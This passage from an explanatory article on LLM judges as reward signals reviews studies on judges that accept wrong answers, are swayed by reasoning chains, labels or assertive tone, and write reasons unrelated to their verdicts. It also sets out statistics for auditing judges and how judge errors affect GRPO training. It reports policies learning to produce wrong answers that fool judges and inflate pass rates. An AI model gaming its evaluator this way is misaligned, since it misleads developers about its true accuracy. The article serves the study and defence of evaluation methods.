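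This works because the judge can now accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so it can accept at most about 7% of wrong answers, assuming that its own answers don't depend on the policy's and that it does as well on the questions the policy got wrong as on the rest. In practice it accepts fewer, because two solvers that are both wrong often give different numbers. When the unaided judge provided the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, as it had under the other rewards.

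The researchers think that seeing an answer anchors the judge, pulling its opinion towards that answer, and that committing to its own answer first removes the pull. This may be right, but committing first may instead have helped mainly because it made the judge work through the problem. The ordinary judge had to reply in a fixed format of at most 256 tokens (word fragments), which listed the score before the explanation. If it followed that order, it gave its score before writing out any arithmetic, so telling it to solve the problem first would have achieved little. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) fits this second explanation, since letting judges reason before the verdict helped in maths and code, where there are steps to check, and made little difference for factual recall. Under either explanation, the remedy works on these problems. But the experiment doesn't establish that a judge with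 room to reason would need it, and training a policy against such a judge raises further problems.

### Hard questions and open text

The policy scored only 20% on GSM8K, although the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge. The researchers had deliberately switched off the policy's reasoning and told it to return a final answer and a trace in a fixed format, which kept accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the models reasoned normally, the gap was necessarily small, because a policy that is right 93% of the time leaves room for a gap of at most seven points.

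The judges themselves may be no harder to fool in that case. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) let Qwen3-8B reason normally on 500 GSM8K questions, and it got 94% right. When the same model judged those answers with the reasoning in view, it accepted 99% of them, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones. The acceptance rate was only five points above the accuracy, but the gap could not have exceeded six points because only 6% of the answers were wrong.

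The danger is therefore greatest on questions that the policy mostly gets wrong, which are often the ones developers most want to train on. The self-play researchers found a similar problem in programming without suppressing any reasoning. They had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and pick the one it judged best. Compared with taking a program at random, this raised the share that passed the hidden tests only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The experiment involved no training, so selecting the answers a judge prefers can be enough to widen the gap.

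Having the judge commit to its own solution first helped less on these programs. It cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong, and a judge's answer is useful as a reference only if the judge can do the task.

Not every training run goes wrong. When the researchers repeated the maths experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs. A developer who did a single run could easily have concluded there was no problem.

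Committing to an answer first is harder with open text, because the method depends on a program that can tell whether two final answers match. If another language model compares the answers instead, it will again wrongly reject correct answers that are worded differently.

Krumdick and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave judges their own answers to the experts' questions as references. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on pairs rose from 0.78 to 0.86 where its own answer was right, and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 where it was wrong. A judge's own long answer is therefore a risky reference unless a person has checked it, since nobody knows in advance whether it is right.

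Even a correct reference can make judging worse in tasks with many good answers, such as consoling someone. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries the original article, the judge's complaints became more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A judge that commits to its own summary first could well lose precision in the same way. For medical answers, it may be safer to have the judge commit only to the point that decides the question, such as whether the drug helps and by how much, and leave the rest of the answer open. The self-play researchers suggest committed rubrics as future work but haven't tested them.

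### When the judge can read the reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and a developer has to decide whether to show it to the judge. The reasoning might expose a mistake, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Tu and colleagues tested this by having judges assess the same answers with and without the reasoning, using 500 questions from each of two factual and two mathematical datasets. One question asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" was. Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album, suggested that the girl might be a fan, and answered Amanda Kessel. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly. The reasoning is coherent after its first mistake, and weaker judges tended to accept such reasoning.

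The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted on Natural Questions, one of the factual datasets. These shares were calculated from the study's results.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, answer only | Qwen3-8B's answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
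| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The small model's reasoning misled the small judge, made almost no difference to GPT-4o and helped the other two judges catch mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all four judges, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looks well organised and plausible even when the answer is wrong. A stronger judge may not solve the problem, because stronger policies also write more convincing reasoning.

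When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see the reasoning behind Qwen3-8B's answers, its agreement with the truth rose from 76% to 84%. But it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from about 9%, and its J fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Overall agreement rose only because most of the answers were wrong. Despite its higher agreement, the judge that sees the reasoning would probably make a worse training reward.

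Tu and colleagues tested what in the reasoning sways a judge by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains. The answers stayed the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, the pass rate fell from 49% to 18%, and with Qwen3-8B as the judge, it fell from 91% to 61%. Putting the statements at the end lowered the rates much less, to 39% and 86%. The statements have no bearing on whether the answer is right, though a judge might reasonably trust a model less for digressing. Making one of the opening statements false lowered the rates slightly further, to 13% and 59%, and adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

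The judges in this study had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and several newer generations of models have appeared since. A judge that works through the problem before it reads the policy's reasoning may be harder to mislead, at least where it can solve the problem. Until someone has tested that on the task at hand, a developer can run the judge with and without this step on a few hundred answers that people have already marked, and compare J rather than overall agreement. The sample should include wrong answers from the strongest policy the judge will face, since GPT-4o would have looked quite safe if tested only on Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

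## When the judge invents its reasons

Along with a pass, a fail or a score, most judges write a rationale, a few sentences of reasons for the verdict. The rationale may not describe how the judge decided, though people naturally read it that way.

Three invented examples using the antibiotics answer illustrate separate faults in a judge's reasons. First, the judge might make a false statement about the answer, failing it because "it never mentions side effects" when it does. Second, the judge might pass the answer and praise its account of the benefit, but would have failed the same words without the line "reviewed by a physician" above them. The praise may be true, but the verdict depended on that line. Third, the judge might write that the answer agrees with the evidence on every point and then fail it, so that the stated reasons contradict the verdict.

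A reader can catch the false statement about side effects by rereading the answer. The same check just as easily catches the school science judge's claim that a student chose quartz, a word the student never used. A reader can spot a contradiction even without the answer. But the rationale doesn't show the influence of the physician's line, and the way to find it is to remove the line and see what changes.

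### Changing the label and leaving the text alone

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran this kind of test on judges of summaries. They call a judge cue-invariant if irrelevant information changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations. For verdicts, the condition is

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

where r is the verdict, X is the texts, and C is a cue with no bearing on their quality, such as a label. Measurable features of the explanation should also stay the same on average, whatever the cue.

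The researchers collected 1,000 new summaries of documents on business, literature, science and other subjects. In most tests, one language model wrote two summaries with the same content in different words, and the judge compared them. Two people also compared 100 pairs each. One called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

The judges saw the pairs under five conditions. Blind had no labels. In Truth, the labels named a language model as the source of summary 1 and an older sentence-extracting program as the source of summary 2, although the second label was false for the matched pairs. Flip swapped those labels, and Placebo added credible-looking badges that carried no information. In Reveal-After, the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels, then saw the Truth labels and could change that verdict.

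The judges were five small open models, all now several generations old. The table shows how often each one preferred summary 1, out of 1,000 verdicts, when it gave its verdict before explaining it.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 |

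Without labels, the judges split their choices roughly evenly, which is reasonable for near-equal texts, though they never declared a tie. With labels, three of the five chose summary 1 every time. Meaningless badges had almost as strong an effect, but shifted Qwen's choices in the opposite direction.

It's less clear what the judges were responding to. The counts for Flip show all five still preferring summary 1 between 750 and 1,000 times after the labels were swapped, which would mean the presence of labels mattered more than their content. But another table in the same paper reports that the swap moved verdicts towards summary 2, and the two tables can't both be right. The labels also seem to affect verdicts only when the summaries differ. When the two summaries were identical, the five models called a tie at least 97.6% of the time despite the labels, although Tapwal and colleagues don't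 specify which instructions the judges had in that test.

To measure explanations separately from verdicts, the researchers kept only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without the labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. Average drift was about 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge. This looks dramatic, perhaps too dramatic. A drift of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very strange for two comments by one judge on the same pair of summaries. There is also no figure for how far explanations drift after a harmless change to the prompt, so it's hard to tell how much of the rewriting the labels caused.

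Another measure was the share of explanations whose meaning was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. It was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the other three models. Even Mistral's explanations were more often closer to the description of the other label. Without the same figure for the Blind condition, we can't tell from these numbers whether seeing the labels made the explanations more like the favoured label's description.

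The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text, or made its tone more assertive without changing its facts. They wanted to know whether judges would reward the padding as "detail" or the tone as "precision". Padding moved 4% to 11% of the direct verdicts towards the padded summary. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations echoed the cue when it was padding, and 48% to 67% did when it was an assertive tone. In their review of healthcare judges, Li and colleagues similarly found that judges took an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility.

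So the study gives good evidence that irrelevant cues can decide a close verdict, and weaker evidence about how they affect explanations. Even a cleaner experiment of this type would not reveal the judge's true reasons. If a judge praises a summary's precision when it has a badge and its organisation when it doesn't, we learn only that the badge changed the explanation. A stable explanation can also be false, since a judge could always choose a text because it is longer and always praise its accuracy. Tapwal and colleagues therefore treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

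### Misdescribed answers and invented flaws in medicine

Li and colleagues use the term "evaluation hallucination" for cases where a judge misdescribes an answer, invents flaws in it or alters the task. They don't report how often any of these happens, and the two studies they cite are about rather different problems.

Curran and colleagues (2024) studied judges for clinical trial design. *CTBench* (Neehal and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same kind of task, used GPT-4o to match the features a trial had recorded about its participants at the start, such as age, with the features a model had proposed. Clinical experts then confirmed the matches. According to the review, Curran and colleagues found that a judge built on GPT-4o "solved" matching problems by changing them. To give an invented example, the judge might add "kidney function" to the trial's list and then credit the model with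 proposing it. The judge's reasons would then fit its verdict, but they would rely on a feature the trial never recorded.

The other is *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025), in which two small open models judged summaries of 30 patients' records. Experts found nine hallucinations in the summaries written by one model, and the judges identified only two of them. The judges also missed a summary that gave a patient's temperature as 39.0 °C, a high fever, when the record had a normal 36.6 °C. These are errors the judges overlooked, so they don't measure how often a judge invents a flaw, and the review offers no other figure that does.

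Vasilev and colleagues print four comments in which the judge's reason doesn't support its mark. In one, the judge lowered the mark for grammar and terminology because the summary left out a man's age, which his record gave as 77. In another, it lowered the mark for redundancy because the summary had added smoking and drinking habits that weren't in the record. Both errors were real and serious, but they belonged under other criteria. The researchers report that the judges frequently confused the criteria, though they don't give a count. In these cases the comments were more useful than the marks, because a developer who looked only at the marks would try to improve the summariser's grammar.

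### A right verdict with a wrong reason

A judge's verdict and its rationale can be right or wrong independently. The judge can recognise a bad answer but misidentify what is wrong with it. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller but correctly lists the side effects. The judge rightly fails the answer, but writes that the answer omits the side effects.

In reinforcement learning, this mistake does almost no harm. The answer gets a reward of 0, as it would have with a perfect rationale, and GRPO uses only the reward. The judge's FNR, FPR and J don't change either, because the verdict was correct. If a judge writes its reasons before its score, a false statement may lead it to a wrong score, but the FNR or FPR will then include that error.

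If another model uses the rationale to edit the chatbot's prompt, the same mistake does a lot of harm. The model adds an instruction to list side effects, which the chatbot was already doing, but nothing about doses, so the next patient gets a longer list and the same dangerous dose. Checking the judge's verdicts against doctors' verdicts would not have warned the developer, because the verdicts agreed.

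A judge's rationale can also contradict its verdict. If the judge correctly explains why an answer is right and then fails it, the policy is trained on a wrong score, but an editor that reads only the explanation may still work well. Such contradictions are easy to look for, and agreement between critique and verdict can serve as one measure of a judge's quality.

Medical researchers already use judges' feedback in this way. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of 49 studies placed a judge inside a system of several AI agents to assess the agents' output and give feedback for improving it. Only 13 of the 49 studies tested their judge for any kind of bias.

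### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge must collect evidence before it gives a verdict. The judge first writes a note on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports every note with an exact passage from the document or the summaries. Once the notes are locked, the judge uses only them to score each criterion from 0 to 5. Finally, it adds up the scores and justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

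Under this procedure, the labels had almost no effect. The five judges declared 824 to 937 ties per 1,000 pairs without labels and 825 to 925 with the Truth labels, and split their remaining verdicts nearly evenly. In Reveal-After, they changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time, compared with 76% to 85% for judges that gave a verdict directly. Padding and an assertive tone changed at most 2% of verdicts.

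Naming the four criteria in the prompt did not have the same effect as requiring notes. Judges with that prompt called at least 710 ties without labels and at most 215 with the Truth labels. The researchers describe this approach as structured reasoning before the decision, but their published prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may have done little reasoning beforehand.

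The evidence-first judge's stability comes mostly from ties. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, as the two human readers confirmed, but a judge that called everything a tie would have looked even more stable. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how well the evidence-first judge tells a good summary from a bad one. Training requires that ability because a policy learns nothing from a tie.

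A developer can simply hide labels from the judge, so the procedure is more useful against cues inside the text, such as tone, that nobody can remove without rewriting the answer. In the published prompt, the judge can still see the labels while it writes its notes and scores. A stricter version could pass only the notes to a fresh copy of the judge, which would score them without seeing the labels or the original texts, though this is untested.

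Requiring exact passages also lets a program search for them. If a judge criticizes an answer for recommending antibiotics for everyone, it has to quote the sentence that does so. If that sentence isn't in the answer, the program can discard the criticism before it reaches a prompt editor. This check would have stopped the complaint about quartz.

Asking a judge for quotes works less well for omissions, because it can't quote what an answer leaves out. To check a claim that an answer about tablets omits side effects, a developer can have a second model look for a passage that mentions them, since one genuine passage would disprove the claim. Searching for the words "side effects" isn't enough, because the answer may instead warn that the tablets can upset the stomach.

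A text search can confirm that a judge's quotation is genuine, but not that the judge drew the right inference from it. The judge that rejected the statement about antibiotics and rhinosinusitis had quoted the right sentence from the Cochrane review, but wrongly decided that it didn't support the statement. It took people who knew some medicine to see the mistake. A judge can also lean towards a verdict before it writes any notes, then pick genuine passages that suit that verdict. Every quotation will then be accurate, but the stated reasons won't be the ones that determined the verdict.

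## Measuring a judge's errors when the right answer is uncertain

To find out how often a judge is wrong, a developer has to compare its verdicts with those of experts on a sample of answers. The experts won't always agree, and some answers have no settled verdict, but a careful audit can still produce error rates accurate enough to act on.

### Collecting answers and labels

The sample should come from the policy's own answers, because a judge may mark one model's answers much more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemma 4 31B, as the judge, had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar gap (0.38 and 0.09), which suggests that the gap isn't simply due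 to Gemma favouring a related model.

A random sample may contain too few answers of one kind. If the policy is right nine times in ten, 200 random answers include only about 20 wrong ones, which is too few to estimate the FPR well. The developer can look for more wrong answers among those the judge rejected, but the ones it wrongly accepted are all in the accepted group, so experts need to read some of both. The developer then has to weight the results. If experts read every rejected answer but only one in ten of the accepted ones, each accepted answer they read counts ten times.

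The experts should label the answers without seeing the judge's verdict, because seeing it pulls people towards agreeing with it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 audit of AI product recommendations, the labelling form displayed the verdict. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) avoided this by giving a clinician only the patient's message and the model's reply. In one case, the model and both judges agreed with the reference label on how urgently the patient needed care, but the clinician thought it was too early to say because the diagnosis would only become clear with time. Someone who had seen the matching labels might not have objected.

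### When the experts disagree

Experts may disagree because one of them is stricter than the others. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked three medical students whether AI answers about patients' records matched the reference answers. The students' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.287, mainly because a first-year student applied a stricter standard than the other two. The researchers treated the majority vote as correct, so the strictest student was outvoted whenever the other two agreed on a different label. The majority may have been right in those cases, but the vote alone can't show that. Comparing how often each expert passes the same answers would at least reveal differences in strictness before anyone combines the labels.

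How the labels are combined can also change how good the judge looks. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on 51%.

When raters disagree, adding another vote usually produces a majority. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark short answers from five models. For most questions, two physicians marked each answer independently, and a third marked it if they had not produced a majority. This happened for 2,770 of 18,000 answers, and the third physician settled 92% of them. But an answer decided by a two-to-one vote is still contested, so it is rather harsh to count it as an error when the judge agrees with the outvoted physician.

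A form that offers only "yes" and "no" forces an expert who finds both reasonable to pick one, and nobody can tell afterwards that the expert would have accepted either. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) suggest letting experts choose every reasonable verdict, or adding a "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three on a forced-choice form.

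They also used real ratings of comments to show what could go wrong. People had rated each comment "very toxic", "toxic" or a combined option for "not toxic" and "hard to say". If 30% of those who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic", the judge with the best ordinary agreement would match people's decisions about which comments to remove only 55% of the time, while another judge would match them 84% of the time. The 30% is an assumption because people weren't asked whether they would accept a second answer, but the example shows how much a missing option can matter.

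For medical answers, a sensible form would let experts choose "right", "wrong", "either verdict is defensible" or "I can't judge this". The last two need to be separate because an expert in another specialty might be able to judge an answer that the first expert can't. The developer can then calculate FNR and FPR from the settled answers and report separately how many were contested and how the judge marked them. Recalculating the rates with every contested answer counted as right, and then with every one counted as wrong, shows how much excluding them affects the rates.

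### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose the experts agree that 100 answers are right and 100 are wrong, and the judge accepts 75 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its FNR is 0.25 and its FPR is 0.10, so

J = 1 − 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.65

Another 200 answers would give a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

J ± 1.96 × √[FNR × (1 − FNR) ÷ right answers + FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ wrong answers]

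which here is 0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.001875 + 0.0009), or about 0.65 ± 0.10. The judge's J is probably somewhere between 0.55 and 0.75. Halving that range would take about four times as many labels. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the sample contains several answers to each question, the developer should instead draw whole questions at random from the sample, many times over, and see how much J varies. Philipp and colleagues calculated their intervals in this way.

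The judge in this example agrees with the experts on 165 of 200 answers, or 82.5%. A second judge that accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 25 of the 100 wrong ones has the same agreement rate and the same J of 0.65. If only 100 of 1,000 answers to hard medical questions were right, the first judge would pass 75 right answers and 90 wrong ones, while the second would pass 90 right answers and 225 wrong ones. The agreement rate does not reflect this tradeoff, and whether 15 more right answers are worth 135 more wrong ones depends on how the answers are used.

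Correcting agreement for chance doesn't solve this. The usual statistic, Cohen's κ, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The first judge's κ is 0.65 when half the answers are right and about 0.50 when one in ten is right, although its error rates are the same in both cases.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall rate. In the audit of product recommendations, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, yet its overall rate was only four percentage points too low. That is accurate enough for estimating the overall rate, but a policy trained on the judge's verdicts receives all 24 wrong ones.

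The best judge in the German study, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a typical physician agreed with the other nine (κ = 0.694 versus 0.709). But it never abstained, whereas the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The κ values don't reflect this difference because the researchers excluded abstentions. The researchers told raters to abstain only if they lacked the expertise, so a judge that never abstains isn't necessarily wrong, but it also never indicates which of its verdicts a physician should check.

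The direction of a judge's errors also depends on which expert the developer trusts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians agreed on 74% of 50 items, and all four AI judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. Agreement among the judges would not have shown that their judgments were correct.

### Breaking the errors down

A judge's errors may cluster on one topic or wording, so the developer should calculate both error rates separately by topic, wording, length and the model that wrote the answer. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five judges accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth accepted its own answers less often.

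Error rates measured on small groups of answers are uncertain. If a topic has only 20 right answers and the judge rejects five, the estimated rejection rate is 0.25, with a 95% interval of about ±0.19. With enough groups, one will look bad by chance, so it's best to confirm a suspicious result on new answers.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested how typing errors affect judges. The researchers gave four judges 3,822 AI responses to questions that invite stereotypes. One question described two employees on a double shift, one of them exhausted by noon, and asked who lacked the stamina. The judges had to decide whether each response picked one person, picked the other or stayed neutral. The researchers then put typing errors into roughly 30% of the words and asked the judges again.

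| Judge | Neutral verdicts that became biased | Biased verdicts that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Typing errors changed 10.7% of Llama's verdicts, but this rate doesn't show the direction of the changes, which were almost all from neutral to biased. A developer using Llama to measure bias in messy text would therefore overestimate it. GPT-5.4's changes were split almost evenly between the two directions. When the researchers combined typing errors with slang and missing punctuation, false alarms were most common for religion (102) and disability (101) and least common for gender (39), although each category had the same number of responses. Most of the false alarms came from the two weaker judges.

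Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to take in the whole response to see that it is neutral, while a single surviving fragment, such as a name, can make it seem to take a side. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. A response counted as "biased" whenever the judge thought it had picked someone, whether or not the choice fitted a stereotype. Nobody checked that the garbled responses kept their meaning, and when a verdict changed, the test didn't show whether the original or the new one was right. Still, if a judge will read hastily typed text, the audit should include some.

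### Repeated runs and tied scores

The developer should also run the judge several times on the same answers, with the settings it will use in training. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judges' scores varied so much between runs that, in the worst cases, they were almost arbitrary. To measure this variation, the developer can run the judge five times on each answer and count how many of the ten pairs of verdicts agree. Four passes and one fail, for example, give six agreeing pairs, or 60%. A judge with high agreement can still be wrong, because it may make the same error on every run.

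Zhang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that the judge with the fewest errors often doesn't train the best policy. They trained small Qwen policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked one rubric criterion at a time. Some judges marked each criterion true or false, and others rated it from 0 to 10. When the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. But training with the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

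This is probably because ratings produce fewer tied scores. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question, and a judge can be accurate on average while giving most of those answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues define the tie rate as the share of answer pairs within a group that receive the same reward. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%. They also count the groups in which every answer gets the same reward, because GRPO learns nothing from them. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings.

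The accuracy figures for ratings and true-or-false verdicts aren't fully comparable. A rating that was one point off still earned 90% credit, while a wrong true-or-false verdict earned none. Three stronger models, not experts, supplied the verdicts that counted as right. Some gains were also tiny. On HealthBench, the smaller policy trained by GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.164 with ratings and 0.158 with true-or-false verdicts.

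Fewer ties don't guarantee better training either. In one medical setting, asking the judge for only a verdict, rather than a critique and then a verdict, raised the tie rate from 35% to 69% and the share of groups with identical rewards from 6% to 39%. The resulting policies scored almost the same on HealthBench (0.262 and 0.261). A judge that gave random marks would produce few ties, but the policy would learn nothing useful from them. The tie rate is worth recording beside J because it measures how often the judge distinguishes between answers, while the expert labels show whether it does so correctly.

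### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Once a developer knows FNR and FPR, it is possible to estimate how many of a policy's answers are right without having experts read them all. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate gives

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) ÷ J

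If the judge from the worked example passes 55% of a new batch, the estimated accuracy is (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ 0.65, or about 69%. The raw pass rate was 14 points too low because the judge rejected many right answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high whenever true accuracy is below FPR ÷ (FPR + FNR), which is 29% for this judge. The judge therefore overstates the accuracy of weak policies and understates that of strong ones. It also multiplies differences between policies by J, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains, so a true improvement of 10 points shows up as 6.5.

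The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one appears. If the new batch has 1,000 answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 81%. Having the judge mark a million answers would narrow it only to about 60% to 80%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels. About nine-tenths of that uncertainty comes from estimating the FNR, since most of the answers are right. Further expert time is therefore best spent finding and labelling more right answers. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten right and ten wrong answers, to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups.

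The correction is unreliable when J is near zero, because it divides by J, so small errors in the measured error rates produce large errors in the estimate. It also needs enough labels of both kinds. The audit of product recommendations had only three labels for items missing from its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero.

For the judge in the example, any pass rate below 10% gives a negative corrected accuracy, and any above 75% gives one over 100%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which brings them into the possible range but doesn't make them correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, and no formula could have recovered them from its verdicts. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values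 were above 100%. For 28 of those 30, the entire confidence interval was also above 100%, which suggests that the correction didn't suit the data and that more labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

The error rates and the pass rate must also count the same thing. *Catching One in Five* measured how many patterns of defect the judge could detect, but the formula requires the share of faulty conversation turns that it flagged. The study therefore presents its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

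### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

The correction allows the share of right answers to change between the audit and the new batch, but it assumes that FNR and FPR stay the same. Training can change them. In the experiment on school maths problems, even judges not used in the training came to accept more of the policy's wrong answers.

Suppose the policy in the example is still right 69% of the time after more training, but its wrong answers have become more convincing and the judge's FPR has risen from 0.10 to 0.30. The pass rate rises from 55% to 61%. A developer who corrects the new pass rate using the old error rates will calculate an accuracy of 79% and report a false gain of ten points, compared with six points in the raw pass rates.

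Fiedler found an even worse case when comparing two models on MMLU-Pro. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to both made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The same arithmetic applies to one policy before and after training. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and sharing error rates only if the difference is small. An alternative, PPI++, starts with the experts' pass rate on a labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest. It doesn't divide by J and performed better in Fiedler's simulations when J was low, but it also needs expert labels for the model being evaluated.

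Each new audit therefore needs fresh answers from the current policy. Rerunning the judge on the old labelled answers is also useful, because it shows whether a new prompt or a provider's update has changed the judge. But it can't show how the judge handles kinds of wrong answer that the policy has only recently started writing.

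## What random judging errors do to reinforcement learning

The policy can't learn to provoke random judging errors the way it can learn to provoke some systematic ones. Random errors can still slow training and lower the accuracy the policy reaches. If they make the judge worse than chance, they push the policy towards wrong answers.

### Why the signal shrinks by J

A right answer receives an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one receives FPR, so the gap between them is J = 1 − FNR − FPR. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 1.

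GRPO measures each reward against the group's average. If a share *a* of the answers is right, that average is

*a* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *a*) × FPR = FPR + J × *a*

Subtracting it from the average reward of each kind of answer gives

right answers: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J × *a*) = J × (1 − *a*)

wrong answers: FPR − (FPR + J × *a*) = −J × *a*

A perfect judge would give 1 − *a* and −*a*, so the errors multiply both by J.

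A variant called Dr. GRPO stops there, but ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for pass-or-fail marks is √[pass rate × (1 − pass rate)]. The errors change the pass rate and therefore this divisor too. As El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show, the signal that remains, as a share of the clean one, is

J × (standard deviation with a perfect judge ÷ standard deviation with this judge)

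Take a judge with an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30, and a question that the policy gets right half the time. J is 0.6. A perfect judge would pass 50% of the answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This judge passes 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 40%, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. The signal is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.49, or about 61% of the clean one, so the division makes almost no difference here. It matters more when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong:

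| Right answers | Answers this judge passes | Signal compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 49% |
| 50% | 40% | 61% |
| 90% | 64% | 38% |

With a perfect judge, GRPO amplifies the signal on very easy and very hard questions because their rewards hardly vary. Random errors make those rewards vary more, which removes much of the amplification. The formula assumes large groups because the standard deviation of the rewards varies a lot between small ones.

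### Whether errors change the speed or the outcome

In *Rate or Fate?* (January 2026), Rad and colleagues asked whether a judge's errors only slow learning or also change its final result. They model each question as a gamble in which the policy chooses among a few recurring approaches, some of which lead to right answers and some to wrong ones. Each training step moves probability from approaches with below-average rewards to those with above-average rewards.

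In the simplest version there is one right approach and one wrong one. If *w* is the probability of a wrong answer, then

rate of change of *w* = −η × (J ÷ standard deviation of the rewards) × *w*² × (1 − *w*)²

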